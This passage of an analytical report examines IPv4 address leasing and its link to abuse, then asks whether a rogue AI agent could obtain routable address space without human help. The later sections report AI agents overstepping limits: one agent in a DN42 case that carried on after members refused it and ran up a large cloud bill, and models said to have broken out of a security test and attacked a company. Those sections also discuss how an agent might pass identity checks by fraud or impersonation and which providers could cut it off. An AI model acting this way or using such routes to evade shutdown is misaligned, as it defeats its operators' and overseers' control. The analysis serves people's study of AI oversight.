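3. Look up which networks announced the top block and the bottom blocks.
4. Discard any bottom block that no network announced separately. It is either unused or reachable only as part of the larger block.
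5. Compare the network that announced each remaining bottom block with the holder's networks and with whichever network announced the top block. If they have a known relationship, the user is an ordinary customer. If they have none, the block is probably leased.

For example, GCI Network held 213.210.0.0/18 and announced it from AS8851. The leasing company IPXO maintained a registry entry for part of that block, 213.210.33.0/24, which AS15169 announced. AS15169 had no known relationship with GCI, so the method classed the /24 as leased.

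It found 47,318 leased blocks, or 4.1% of all announced IPv4 blocks. These covered only 0.9% of the announced address space because leased blocks tend to be small. About 60% of the leased blocks were in RIPE NCC's region.

To test the method, Du and colleagues collected 9,478 blocks that brokers were leasing out and 5,378 unleased blocks from five large internet providers. The method labelled 7,856 of these blocks as leased, 7,735 of them correctly, for a precision of 98%. It found 82% of the real leases. Nearly all the leases it missed were blocks that nobody was announcing.

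The method's precision is probably lower on the full data than in the test, because almost two thirds of the test blocks were leases, whereas ordinary customers' blocks outnumber leases by more than two to one in the full data. The method mislabelled 2.2% of the unleased test blocks, and at that rate between 5% and 6% of the 47,318 blocks it labelled as leased would be wrong. Mergers cause some of these errors. The method labelled 1,233 blocks as leased out by PSINet, a provider that closed in 2002, and most of those were false positives because the researchers' data didn't show that Cogent had acquired PSINet.

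The method also misses leases. *From Scarcity to Opportunity*, a 2025 study by Degen, Du and colleagues at the University of Twente and the internet research centre CAIDA, identified 366 blocks that had disappeared from two brokers' marketplaces, presumably because someone had rented them. The method classified only 129 of them (35%) as leased. Some of the others may have been withdrawn by their lessors or not yet announced by their tenants, but the true number of leases could well be higher than the published one.

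The Twente and CAIDA team counted 62,944 leased blocks between 11 January and 10 February 2025, or 6.1% of announced blocks. That is about a third more than the earlier study counted ten months before, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the team included every block announced over a whole month, twice as long as in the earlier study. Li and colleagues provide a better guide to growth because they followed the number over time. They found a rise of almost 30% in four years, from about 35,000 leased blocks to 45,000.

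### Five times, three times or twice as likely

Du and colleagues claim that leased address space is five times as likely to be abused as other space. They checked whether the network announcing each block was on Spamhaus's list of networks used for spam, botnets and other malicious activity. Listed networks announced 541 of the leased blocks and 2,224 of the 1,100,025 others. This measures the host's reputation, so a leased block counts as abused if its host is on the list, even if nobody has ever complained about it.

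Degen and colleagues looked for the leased addresses themselves in FireHOL, a public collection of 253 blocklists. They compared each leased block with a random unleased block of the same size. The main comparison used FireHOL's "Level 1" list, which combines eight lists and is meant to have no false positives. They then repeated the comparison with nearly the whole collection.

| Study | What counted as abuse | Leased | Not leased | Ratio |
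|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, April 2024 | The announcing network is on Spamhaus's list | 1.1% | 0.2% | 5.7 |
| Degen and colleagues, early 2025 | At least one address is on the Level 1 list | 0.518% | 0.179% | 2.89 |
| Degen and colleagues, early 2025 | At least one address is on the broader lists | 32.0% | 17.4% | 1.84 |

(The first ratio is 5.7 when calculated from the full counts. Du and colleagues round it down to five.)

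The studies differ in what they looked up, which lists they used, whether they matched blocks by size, and when they collected their data. The published figures don't show how much each difference affects the results, but the choice of list clearly matters a great deal, since Degen and colleagues got two very different ratios from the same leases.

The underlying rates differ even more. On an average day, about 326 of the 62,944 leased blocks were on the Level 1 list, but about 20,000 were on the broader lists. A block counts as listed if even one of its addresses is, and more than half of the entries in the full collection are for proxies and similar services, which hide a user's address and aren't abusive in themselves. Degen and colleagues treat the Level 1 list as a lower bound on abuse and the broader lists as an upper bound.

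The narrow result also depends on so few blocks that small errors could change it. Degen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a hijacked block for a leased one. If 50 of the 326 blocks were hijacked, the ratio would fall from 2.9 to about 2.4.

None of these ratios measures the share of all abuse that comes from leased space. In Du and colleagues' data, leases made up about 20% of the blocks that listed networks announced. Degen and colleagues found that leased blocks accounted for 4.2% of entries on the Level 1 list and 13.5% in the full collection. By all three measures, most abuse comes from addresses that the researchers did not identify as leased. Even 4.2% is a lot, though, because leased space had made up only 0.9% of announced address space the year before.

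Spam is an exception, since leased blocks were 1.55 times less likely than others to appear on FireHOL's spam lists. Those lists contained only about 58,500 different addresses, 0.1% of the collection, so this is weak evidence that spammers avoid leases. IPXO's records suggest the opposite. ARIN's *Facing and mitigating IP address abuse in IPv4 transfer and lease markets* (2022), a guest post about IPXO's platform, reports that the company handled more than 22,000 abuse incidents in the third quarter of 2022, and that spam made up 61% of the incidents involving blocks from ARIN's region.

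### Does leasing cause the abuse?

Some leased blocks are on blocklists because of an earlier user. Raffaele Sommese, who co-wrote the Twente and CAIDA study, gave an Italian example in a webinar described in IPXO's *IPv4 Leasing* (2025). Italy's Piracy Shield scheme lets rights holders have addresses blocked on suspicion of illegal streaming. Some of those addresses were leased, and they stayed blocked after the lease ended and a legitimate customer took over.

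Not all blocklist listings of leased addresses predate the lease. Degen and colleagues followed 18,758 new leases and found that the share of blocks on blocklists was fairly stable before the lease began, then rose. Listings for automated nuisances such as comment spam and login attempts were up by 60% after 30 days and by 269% after 150 days. Listings for proxies and attacks also rose strongly. Malware listings had barely changed after 30 days, and their later rise came mostly from leases that began in a single month. Listings for email spam showed no clear change. Among blocks that became listed during a lease, the median time to the first listing was 27 days, although the lease start dates could be wrong by up to 16 days either way.

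This shows that much of the abuse happened during the lease, but not that leasing caused it. Many of the blocks may have been idle beforehand, and a block with no machines on it can't send anything. An unleased block that a company puts into use may also pick up listings. Showing that leasing was the cause would have required comparing new leases with unleased blocks that came into use at the same time.

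The unleased comparison group has a similar problem. It matched the leased blocks only in size, so it could include quiet corporate networks and unused space. Tenants are more likely to run hosting, VPN or proxy services, which attract abuse however they get their addresses. Neither study compared leased and unleased blocks at the same hosting company, which would be a much fairer test.

Proxy companies probably account for much of the difference. Leased blocks were 2.59 times as likely as others to be on lists of proxies and anonymity services, the largest gap of any category. According to Kentik, much of the address space that disappeared from Ukrainian networks after the 2022 Russian invasion was leased out to help pay for keeping the country online. KrebsOnSecurity reported in June 2025 that nearly all the ranges Kentik had identified by then belonged to commercial proxy services. Doug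 Madory said proxy and VPN providers were often the customers most willing to pay the rent.

Proxy services have lawful uses, such as comparing prices and collecting data from websites, but criminals also use them heavily to hide where attacks come from. A blocklist entry for a proxy is therefore weak evidence of whether the company renting the block is criminal, is careless or just has a few bad customers.

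Some abusers choose leases deliberately. In *Bulletproof Hosting*, a Spamhaus article about hosts that cater to criminals, Arnold (2026) explains that a new host can set up a company and get an AS number fairly easily, but IPv4 addresses are harder to get. New hosts, honest or not, therefore often turn to brokers.

Abusers seem to keep their blocks for more than a month, though low rents would let them switch monthly. Degen and colleagues found that 44% of leases lasted only a month, yet leases of five months or more were overrepresented among those on blocklists. This isn't strong evidence, because longer leases have more time to be listed and only 136 of 20,351 leases were listed. Still, the share of listed blocks kept rising for five months, which is hard to explain if tenants discard a block as soon as it gets a bad reputation. *Innovative Approaches to Combating SPAM*, by IPXO employees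 Puzakova and Anfalovas, mentions industry concerns that short leases carry more risk, but gives no data.

The most likely explanation is that leasing attracts types of business with more abuse than average, including some criminals who would otherwise have trouble getting addresses. No one knows whether these businesses would behave better if they owned their addresses.

### Blocks that were sold

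Sold blocks are a useful comparison for leased ones, because a sale costs more than a lease and puts the new holder's name in the registry. *A First Look at the Misuse and Abuse of the IPv4 Transfer Market* (Giotsas, Livadariu and Gigis, 2020) covers about 29,000 blocks transferred between 2009 and 2019. Of the transferred blocks that networks were announcing, 40% had appeared on a blocklist at least once, compared with 6% of blocks that had not been transferred.

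According to the introduction, transferred space was 4 to 25 times more likely to be listed, depending on the type of abuse. The paper's table shows a ratio as high as 43 for fraudulent services, where the rates were 9.6% for transferred space and 0.22% for other space. These ratios are higher than the ones for leases, but they don't show that buyers are worse than tenants, because they cover about ten years of listings, while Degen and colleagues looked at a single month.

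Large blocks also inflate the 40%, because one bad address among millions is enough for a block to count. When the researchers divided all the space into /24s, the figures fell to 6% for transferred space and 1% for the rest. For spam, whether transferred space looks worse than the rest depends on whether one counts blocks or addresses. Transferred blocks were more likely than others to contain a listed spammer (0.9% against 0.1%), but transferred addresses made up 16% of all address space and only 12% of listed spam addresses.

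Giotsas and colleagues did more than the leasing studies to rule out innocent explanations. They found that networks that had taken part in transfers were very similar in business type to those that hadn't. Transferred addresses were still overrepresented on most lists after they removed cloud companies and other very large networks, whose customers cause a lot of abuse. Listings peaked within a year after the transfer, or somewhat later if machines had already been active on the block.

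The researchers classed some networks as hijackers, criminal-friendly hosts or long-term hosts of botnet control servers. Of these networks, 47% had bought or sold addresses, compared with about 15% of all networks. Almost a third had done both, possibly to swap blocklisted addresses for clean ones.

Permanently transferred blocks also attracted more abuse, so the fact that leases are temporary can't be the whole problem. Both markets move addresses to companies that want to use them, and a bad host can use either to get a block with no record of abuse.

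### What leasing platforms do

A leasing platform, or broker, usually checks the tenant, passes on abuse reports and tries to protect the value of the lessor's block. Many brokers also manage ROAs, help get addresses removed from blocklists, or "park" idle blocks by announcing them from their own networks. *Swamp Space 2026* (Kristoff, 2026) adds that brokers may scan their blocks regularly and monitor blocklists.

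IPXO has published the most detail about how this works. In *Spam Wars*, a talk to North American network operators, Anfalovas (2024) said Spamhaus had been listing the company's address blocks faster than staff could resolve the cases. In 2023 IPXO tried three remedies in turn.

IPXO began with reverse DNS, which links an address to a name. Some tenants had been giving their addresses obviously false names and changing the names about once a week, so IPXO turned off tenants' control of them by default. Spam reports fell, then rose above their earlier level as malicious customers returned through other companies.

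IPXO then tightened its customer checks. Applicants needed a working website and email address, and sometimes legal documents. Staff checked applicants against sanctions lists and reviewed how they handled abuse. The approval rate fell from 50% to 25%, and IPXO banned more than 10% of its customers. It also lost revenue and faced about two weeks of denial-of-service attacks.

After that, most of the remaining spam came from unused blocks that outsiders had hijacked. IPXO responded by parking idle blocks and asking lessors for control of their ROAs. According to Puzakova and Anfalovas, these measures cut the average time to deal with a case from three or four days to one. They also report that spam fell from 70–100% of IPXO's abuse cases to 5–10%.

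A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer spam cases, and IPXO was describing its own success. But its account includes plenty that a company would rather not advertise, and it suggests that customer checks meaningfully reduce abuse and that there had been more than a few bad tenants.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. IPXO's *IPv4 Leasing Statistics*, updated in June 2026, puts copyright complaints at 24% of the reports its software handles, spam at 19% and malware at 16%. The software handles 98% of cases without staff, but that figure doesn't measure whether the abuse stopped.

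Penalties for abuse from leased addresses can be mild. IPXO limited clients to two abuse incidents a month, which angered some hosting companies, and LowEndBox, a site about cheap hosting, published IPXO's reply. A client who exceeded the limit had to pay a fee. A Spamhaus listing could lead to suspension, but a suspended client only lost the right to buy new services and kept the blocks it was already leasing. In November 2023, IPXO suspended its fee for handling incidents manually.

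IPXO argues that leased space isn't inherently riskier and that good checks and clear records can greatly reduce abuse. Most leases look clean on the stricter measures, with more than 99% of leased blocks absent from the Level 1 list on an average day. But an unlisted block isn't necessarily free of abuse, and a market can have several times the usual rate of abuse even if most of its customers are lawful.

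### Where the abuse is concentrated

In April 2024, 9,217 networks were announcing leased blocks, but a few hosts with many leases can strongly affect the averages. Stark Industries, which appeared two weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, was among the five networks announcing the most leased blocks in both RIPE NCC's and ARIN's regions. The European Union sanctioned it in 2025, after Russian state-backed hackers had used it for denial-of-service attacks and phishing.

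Leasing is more concentrated in some regions than in others. Cloud Innovation accounted for 2,014 of the 2,235 leased blocks (90%) in AFRINIC's region, while the three largest lessors in RIPE NCC's region together accounted for less than 10%. Neither study reported abuse rates for individual lessors.

The evidence about brokers comes mainly from Spamhaus. Arnold writes that abuse tends to concentrate at certain brokers, carriers and data centres, and that larger brokers and carriers are more likely to check their customers properly. When a broker keeps serving criminal hosts, Spamhaus may list more of the broker's address space. Some brokers have responded by leasing listed blocks to unsuspecting new customers, apparently to pressure Spamhaus into removing the listing.

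There are no published abuse figures by broker to test this against, and Degen and colleagues anonymized their two brokers. Spamhaus also has an interest in showing that its listings work. But it sees more of these cases than almost anyone, and IPXO's experience supports the idea that rejected customers look for another way to get addresses.

Tenants can't tell from the rent whether a block was recently blocklisted. Degen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.007) between the rents of 930 /24 blocks and their recent blocklist records.

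Carriers can also change the market. AT&T announced blocks for many proxy services under its own AS number, which hid the tenant's network from anyone looking at the route. In February 2025 it changed its terms and gave affected customers until September to announce their addresses from their own AS numbers. A proxy-tracking company expected many of those customers to move to less strict carriers.

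### Why a rented block can have a valid ROA

A hijacker normally has no access to the certificate for a stolen block, but a tenant can ask the holder to sign a ROA. Some brokers require lessors to sign one.

A tenant may need a ROA to be reachable. In an example from Li and colleagues, a holder has a ROA for 45.3.0.0/20 that names its own network, AS4385, and the tenant wants to announce 45.3.1.0/24 from AS13527. The holder's ROA covers the smaller block but doesn't name AS13527, so the tenant's announcement is invalid until the holder signs a second ROA that does.

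This may be one reason why leased blocks are more likely than others to have ROAs. Du and colleagues found 66 ROAs for every 100 leased blocks and 46 for every 100 others. These aren't coverage rates, because a block can have several ROAs. Of the ROAs for leased blocks, 1.6% authorised a network on Spamhaus's list, compared with 0.2% for other blocks. A spammer can now rent a block and pass the ROA check that might have rejected a hijacked route.

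Li and colleagues found that the lessor still controlled the ROA for 34,618 of the 44,591 leased blocks they examined, and 1,392 of those were invalid at the time. They recommend that registries let a holder hand over ROA control for just the leased block. Some registries already allow this, but few people use it.

The same control lets a lessor act quickly against an abusive tenant. The lessor can replace the tenant's ROA with one for AS0 so that validating networks reject the announcement, even if the tenant's transit provider ignores complaints. Du and colleagues found that IPXO had used AS0 between leases of one block they examined.

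## Whether an AI agent could obtain address space without human help

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, usually with access to a browser, a command line or paid online services. Some companies already let agents open accounts and register domain names for the people who run them. Spammers have mostly obtained address space through emails, web forms and payments, so an agent could in principle try the same methods.

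The main concern is a rogue agent, meaning one that acts without permission from its developer or operator. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports such a case, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether a rogue agent could get address space depends on what kind of network presence it would need and what counts as human help.

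### Three kinds of network presence

Most software on the internet needs only the address that comes with a rented server. That address is in the host's block, the host's network announces it, and complaints about it go to the host. If the host closes the account, the customer loses both the machine and the address.

A tenant can lease addresses from one company and get machines from another. A /24 block, which has 256 addresses, leases for about $100 a month, and the host announces it from its own AS. If the host ends its service, the tenant can take the block to another host. An outsider may not be able to identify the tenant, but the lessor and the host know who is paying them, or at least what name the customer gave.

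A customer with its own AS announces the block itself, through transit providers it has chosen. If it has two providers, it stays reachable when one drops it. But having its own AS makes the customer publicly visible, because the registry publishes a name and contact details for the AS number, and public routing archives record the blocks it has originated.

| Presence | What it adds | What outsiders can see | Who can end it |
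|---|---|---|---|
| Address of a rented server | A way to reach one machine | The host | The host |
| Leased block announced by a host | At least 256 addresses, which can move to another host | The lessor and the host, sometimes the tenant | The lessor, the host or the host's transit providers |
| Block announced from the customer's own AS | A choice of transit providers and control over routing | The AS number, its registered name, its blocks and its neighbours | The lessor, the registry, the data centre, or all the transit providers together |

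### The claim in five premises

The claim that an agent could establish itself on the internet with its own address space, and without human help, requires all of these to be true:

1. Its own address space gives an agent something that a rented server doesn't.
2. An agent can handle the contracts, payments and records remotely.
3. An agent can meet the identity checks with no person standing behind it.
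4. Hosts and transit providers keep serving the agent.
5. The agent's presence lasts long enough to matter.

Hijacking a block instead of leasing one would remove only some of these requirements. A hijacker doesn't need the holder's consent, but it needs a network that will accept its announcement and pass it on, so it must still become a company's customer or break into a network that already is one. Stealing a block through the registry means deceiving the registry's staff or having an accomplice among them. Leasing is the simplest case to test because the agent could do everything openly except identify itself.

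### What an agent would gain from its own addresses

A capable language model needs a great deal of computing power, and a leased /24 doesn't provide any. An agent that uses a commercial model would still depend on an account with the company that runs the model, and an agent with its own copy of a model would still need servers with suitable chips.

An agent doesn't need its own block of addresses to communicate. It can connect to websites and mail services through an address it shares with many other customers. If other machines need to reach the agent, a domain name can point to whatever server it is renting at the time.

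A block would be more useful for abuse because an agent could spread spam over 256 addresses, or move the same addresses to a new host after complaints. With its own AS, the agent would also be the first to receive complaints about its traffic, and it could ignore them until the complainants went to its transit provider. Human spammers pay for these advantages.

For an agent that only needs to keep running, its own network could make matters worse by adding companies that can shut it down. Suppose that each company has a 10% chance of cutting the agent off in a given month, and that the companies decide independently. An agent that announces a leased block from its own AS through one transit provider needs the lessor, the registry, the data centre and the transit provider all to keep serving it. The chance that they do is

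0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%

A second transit provider raises the arrangement's chance of surviving a month only to about 72%, because any of the other three companies can still end it. If the agent instead had an ordinary server at each of four unrelated hosts, and each host had a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given month, the chance of losing all four servers in the same month would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

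The 10% figure is made up, and real companies don't decide independently, since they read the same blocklists and receive the same warnings. But the comparison shows why address space is a poor measure of how hard an agent would be to remove. The first premise is true for an agent that sends spam or hosts scams, but mostly false for one that is only trying to survive.

### Contracts, payments and records

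Getting address space rarely requires physical presence. Tenants find blocks on brokers' websites, holders sign ROAs through a registry's online portal, and hosts announce the blocks from routers they already have. The person who took over Link Telecom's blocks dealt with its transit provider by email, using a domain that had lapsed.

Some companies have begun to redesign these processes for agents. In April 2026 the network company Cloudflare (2026) announced a scheme, developed with the payments company Stripe, that lets agents create accounts and start subscriptions for their users. An agent can also register a domain and put an application online without the user having to visit a dashboard, copy an access token or enter card details, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026).

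The scheme shows that an agent can handle the routine work of becoming a Cloudflare customer, but not that it can become one by itself. The user may never open Cloudflare's website, but Stripe still attests to the user's identity and passes on a payment token, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (2026), a summary of the launch announcement. The agent also gets hosting on Cloudflare's network, which is closer to renting a server than to having its own address block.

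Tests of general ability show a similar trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models finished fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also examined over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let AI systems carry out transactions rather than only read or analyse data.

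These results cover models released by October 2025, and the best models are now considerably more capable. Leasing a block and asking a host to announce it is also fairly simple compared with much of the programming agents do. So the second premise is probably true, at least for an agent with money and a customer identity that companies will accept.

### Two agents that applied to join DN42

The closest published example of an agent trying to join a routed network comes from DN42, where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Its members register autonomous system (AS) numbers and address blocks, connect to each other through encrypted tunnels and exchange routes over BGP. Some are preparing to run an AS on the public internet. DN42 uses private addresses, so joining it doesn't give anyone address space that the public internet can reach.

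On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to register it (Lan Tian, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, 2026). It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. It said its instructions prevented it from writing code in the shared repository where DN42 keeps its registrations, so it asked an administrator to create the entries. It set a deadline of the following week, when the Amazon Web Services (AWS) key its user had supplied would expire.

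The members told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. When it replied that it couldn't write to the repository without explicit permission, they told it to ask its owner. One member thought the message didn't sound much like an agent and might be a scam, and others worried that an "index" meant scanning everybody's machines. The refusal only delayed the agent, which later itself submitted a proposed change to the repository and ran servers on AWS.

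The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and was left with an AWS bill of $6,531.30. The same amount would have rented 63 /24s for a month at $102.40 each. Renting a small block therefore costs little compared with the computing that a badly supervised agent can use.

A person chose this agent's goal, gave it access to a cloud account and paid for what it used.

Another agent, also following its operator's instructions, had submitted a correct registration about two months earlier, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table. Lan Tian concludes that it never connected to any other member. The published account doesn't explain why. The agent may have failed to configure its router or to find a member willing to connect, or the operator may have lost interest.

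Even so, the earlier case shows that a registered block is reachable only if another network accepts its announcement. On DN42 that means finding a volunteer, while the public internet usually requires a contract with a host or transit provider.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of an AI agent obtaining publicly routable address space by itself. This is limited reassurance, because registries don't record whether a customer is software, and an agent using a plausible company name would look like any other tenant in the routing data.

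### What the tests found about identity checks

Banks, cloud companies and other businesses often verify a new customer's identity before providing a service, a practice known as "know your customer" (KYC). RepliBench, a set of tests that the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other machines and keep the copies running, including passing such checks. The five models in the original study could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks.

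On 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves successfully in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

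The 60% is an average over many kinds of task, so it doesn't show how often models pass an identity check. It also says little about whether a model could complete a whole chain of tasks. Suppose that getting a block takes five steps and that an agent has a 60% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and the agent gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing all five is

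0.6⁵ = 0.078, or about 8%

If an agent can try each step three times, its chance of passing a single step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and its chance of completing all five to about 72%. Retries are realistic for technical work, because an agent can often rerun a failed program. They are less realistic for an identity check, because a company that has rejected one application may look harder at the next. If the agent gets only one attempt at the identity check and three at every other step, its chance of completing all five is 46%. If it can't pass the check at all, it will fail however well it does the other four steps.

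RepliBench is also better evidence of what models can't do than of what they can. The institute tested the tasks separately, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. It reasoned that a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate itself, but that passing all of them wouldn't guarantee success. Low scores in 2023 were therefore reassuring. The higher scores of 2025 removed much of that reassurance, but they don't show that a model could deceive a real company, and none of the tests covers address blocks.

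### A customer with nobody behind it

An AI agent has no passport and isn't a legal person, so it can't truthfully pass a check that requires either. It can become a customer only if a company doesn't check, or accepts evidence that is false or belongs to somebody else.

Companies in this business sometimes fail to ask, as the multinational transit provider did with the impostor who hijacked LACNIC's addresses in July 2025. Nothing in the public accounts suggests an AI system was involved, but the impostor apparently did everything remotely.

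Brokers often ask for more, and IPXO rejected three quarters of applicants after it tightened its checks in 2023. Those checks were aimed at people, and some abusive customers had real companies and documents. An agent with neither a company nor documents would be at a disadvantage compared with those customers.

The obstacle for an AI agent is showing who is responsible for the network, rather than size or wealth. Individuals with much less money than a cloud company run their own ASes on the public internet as a hobby, and they register them using their own identity papers. An agent with no person or organization responsible for it couldn't meet this requirement, even if it were well funded.

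*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that companies check agents as well as people, using a framework called "Know Your Agent". A company would find out who operates an agent, which legal person is ultimately behind it, what model and tools it uses, and how much it may spend. It would also ask for evidence linking the agent's actions to somebody's instructions, and a way for a human owner to pause the agent.

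This would suit a service like Cloudflare's, where the agent identifies itself as an agent. It would be less effective against an agent that posed as a small hosting company, because the broker would have no reason to apply the special checks. In that case, the ordinary check of which person or company is signing the contract would matter more.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strict identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, for services that a rogue AI might use, such as cloud companies, online financial services and work platforms like Upwork. It doesn't mention address brokers or transit providers, but the same reasoning applies to them.

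This approach has drawbacks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider identity checks by cloud providers incompatible with other rules, particularly on privacy. Honest customers would have to hand over more personal information, and a small host with a legitimate reason for discretion could find it harder to get service.

Checks on computing power would also miss most address customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to count the hours a customer uses AI chips and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold, but a network can announce a /24 without using any AI chips. The paper also notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others. A check by the lessor or transit provider would be more relevant to address space, though it too would work only if other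 companies the customer might try applied a similar standard.

### Which people count as help

Whether the third premise holds depends partly on what "without human help" means. The DN42 agents clearly had help, because their operators gave them instructions and, in the May case, money. A rogue agent might involve people in less obvious ways.

An agent might obtain a block by deceiving an employee into approving its application. The employee would have made the plan work, but only by doing an ordinary job badly, and it would be strange to count that as human help. The attacker who took Link Telecom's blocks also relied on a transit provider's staff, and nobody would call those staff accomplices. For security purposes, the agent would have obtained the block without help.

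A person paid to sign a contract supplies the legal identity that the agent lacks, so this should count as human help even if the person believes the client is an ordinary business. Needing this help doesn't necessarily make the danger smaller. Plenty of people accept small jobs online without asking much about the client, which is presumably why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes work platforms in its list. But investigators can question the signatory, who may also withdraw once complaints arrive.

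An agent that impersonated a real company would pass the check without anyone knowingly helping it. This would work only until the real company found out and complained, as happened in the LACNIC case.

The strictest version of the third premise, that an agent could truthfully pass a proper identity check with no person behind it, is therefore false. A looser version, that an agent could get through by fraud or because a company is careless, is plausible. The best evidence is that people have done this repeatedly. No one has published a test of an agent doing it against a real broker, registry or transit provider.

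### Would providers keep serving an agent?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which cites earlier work by the AI evaluation group METR, warns that finding the hardware running a rogue AI could be very difficult or effectively impossible. It says an AI confined to data centres would be relatively simple to shut down, because someone could turn the machines off. An AI that had spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop, and the paper says it is unclear whether doing so would be technically feasible.

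Legitimate companies can refuse to serve such a customer. A host can close the account, a lessor can end the lease and sign a ROA for AS0, and a transit provider can stop carrying the routes.

This reply works only if the companies know what they are dealing with. A host will notice an unpaid bill or many spam complaints, but it has much less reason to investigate a customer that pays on time and attracts no attention. Looking for suspicious patterns of computer use may not help, because *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* leaves open whether a misused model would stand out from a cloud provider's other heavy users.

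An agent with its own address space would be easier to identify than one without it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes the difficulty of finding machines that could be almost anywhere. If an agent had its own address space, investigators could contact the companies listed in the path of its BGP route. The route doesn't necessarily lead to the computer that runs the model, because a network can forward traffic elsewhere, as denial-of-service protection companies do. But blocking the route would still take the address space away from the agent.

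An agent hiding on thousands of home computers, on the other hand, would use the addresses those computers already had, and would be hard to shut down whether or not it held an address block. The argument that rogue agents could be hard to find therefore gives little support to the claim that they could keep their own address space.

Transit providers can take years to refuse a hijacker. Bitcanal still had transit almost four years after the first public report of its hijacks.

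Providers might be less patient with an AI agent than they were with Bitcanal, a registered company whose owner signed contracts and answered accusations. Its providers could see it as a troublesome but real business. A provider that discovered an agent had signed a contract under a false name would have a simple reason to end it. The provider might also face more public pressure over a rogue AI system than over another spammer, though nobody has tested this.

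The fourth premise is plausible for an agent that causes no trouble and has a convincing identity. It is much less plausible once the agent sends spam or a victim complains, which is when its own addresses would be most useful.

### How long would be long enough?

Some kinds of abuse need very little time, as the short hijacks in the SpamTracer study showed. In the study by Degen and colleagues, the leased blocks that were blocklisted were typically listed after about four weeks, so an agent that needed a block for a single spam campaign could finish within the first month of a lease.

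An agent that depended on the block as a permanent base would have a harder task. It would have to pay the rent every month, replace hosts that dropped it, answer questions from the lessor and keep the registry records and ROAs up to date. One mistake could make the block unreachable, and the agent would then need another way to get online and fix the mistake.

Keeping access to machines was among the tasks that models did worst in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. Newer models are probably better at this, but the institute's figures don't measure by how much. Keeping a lessor and a transit provider satisfied is a different problem from keeping a server running, because it depends on what other people decide.

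The DN42 agent is not evidence that an AI agent can operate independently for long, because its AWS key was due to expire within a week and its operator could stop it at any time.
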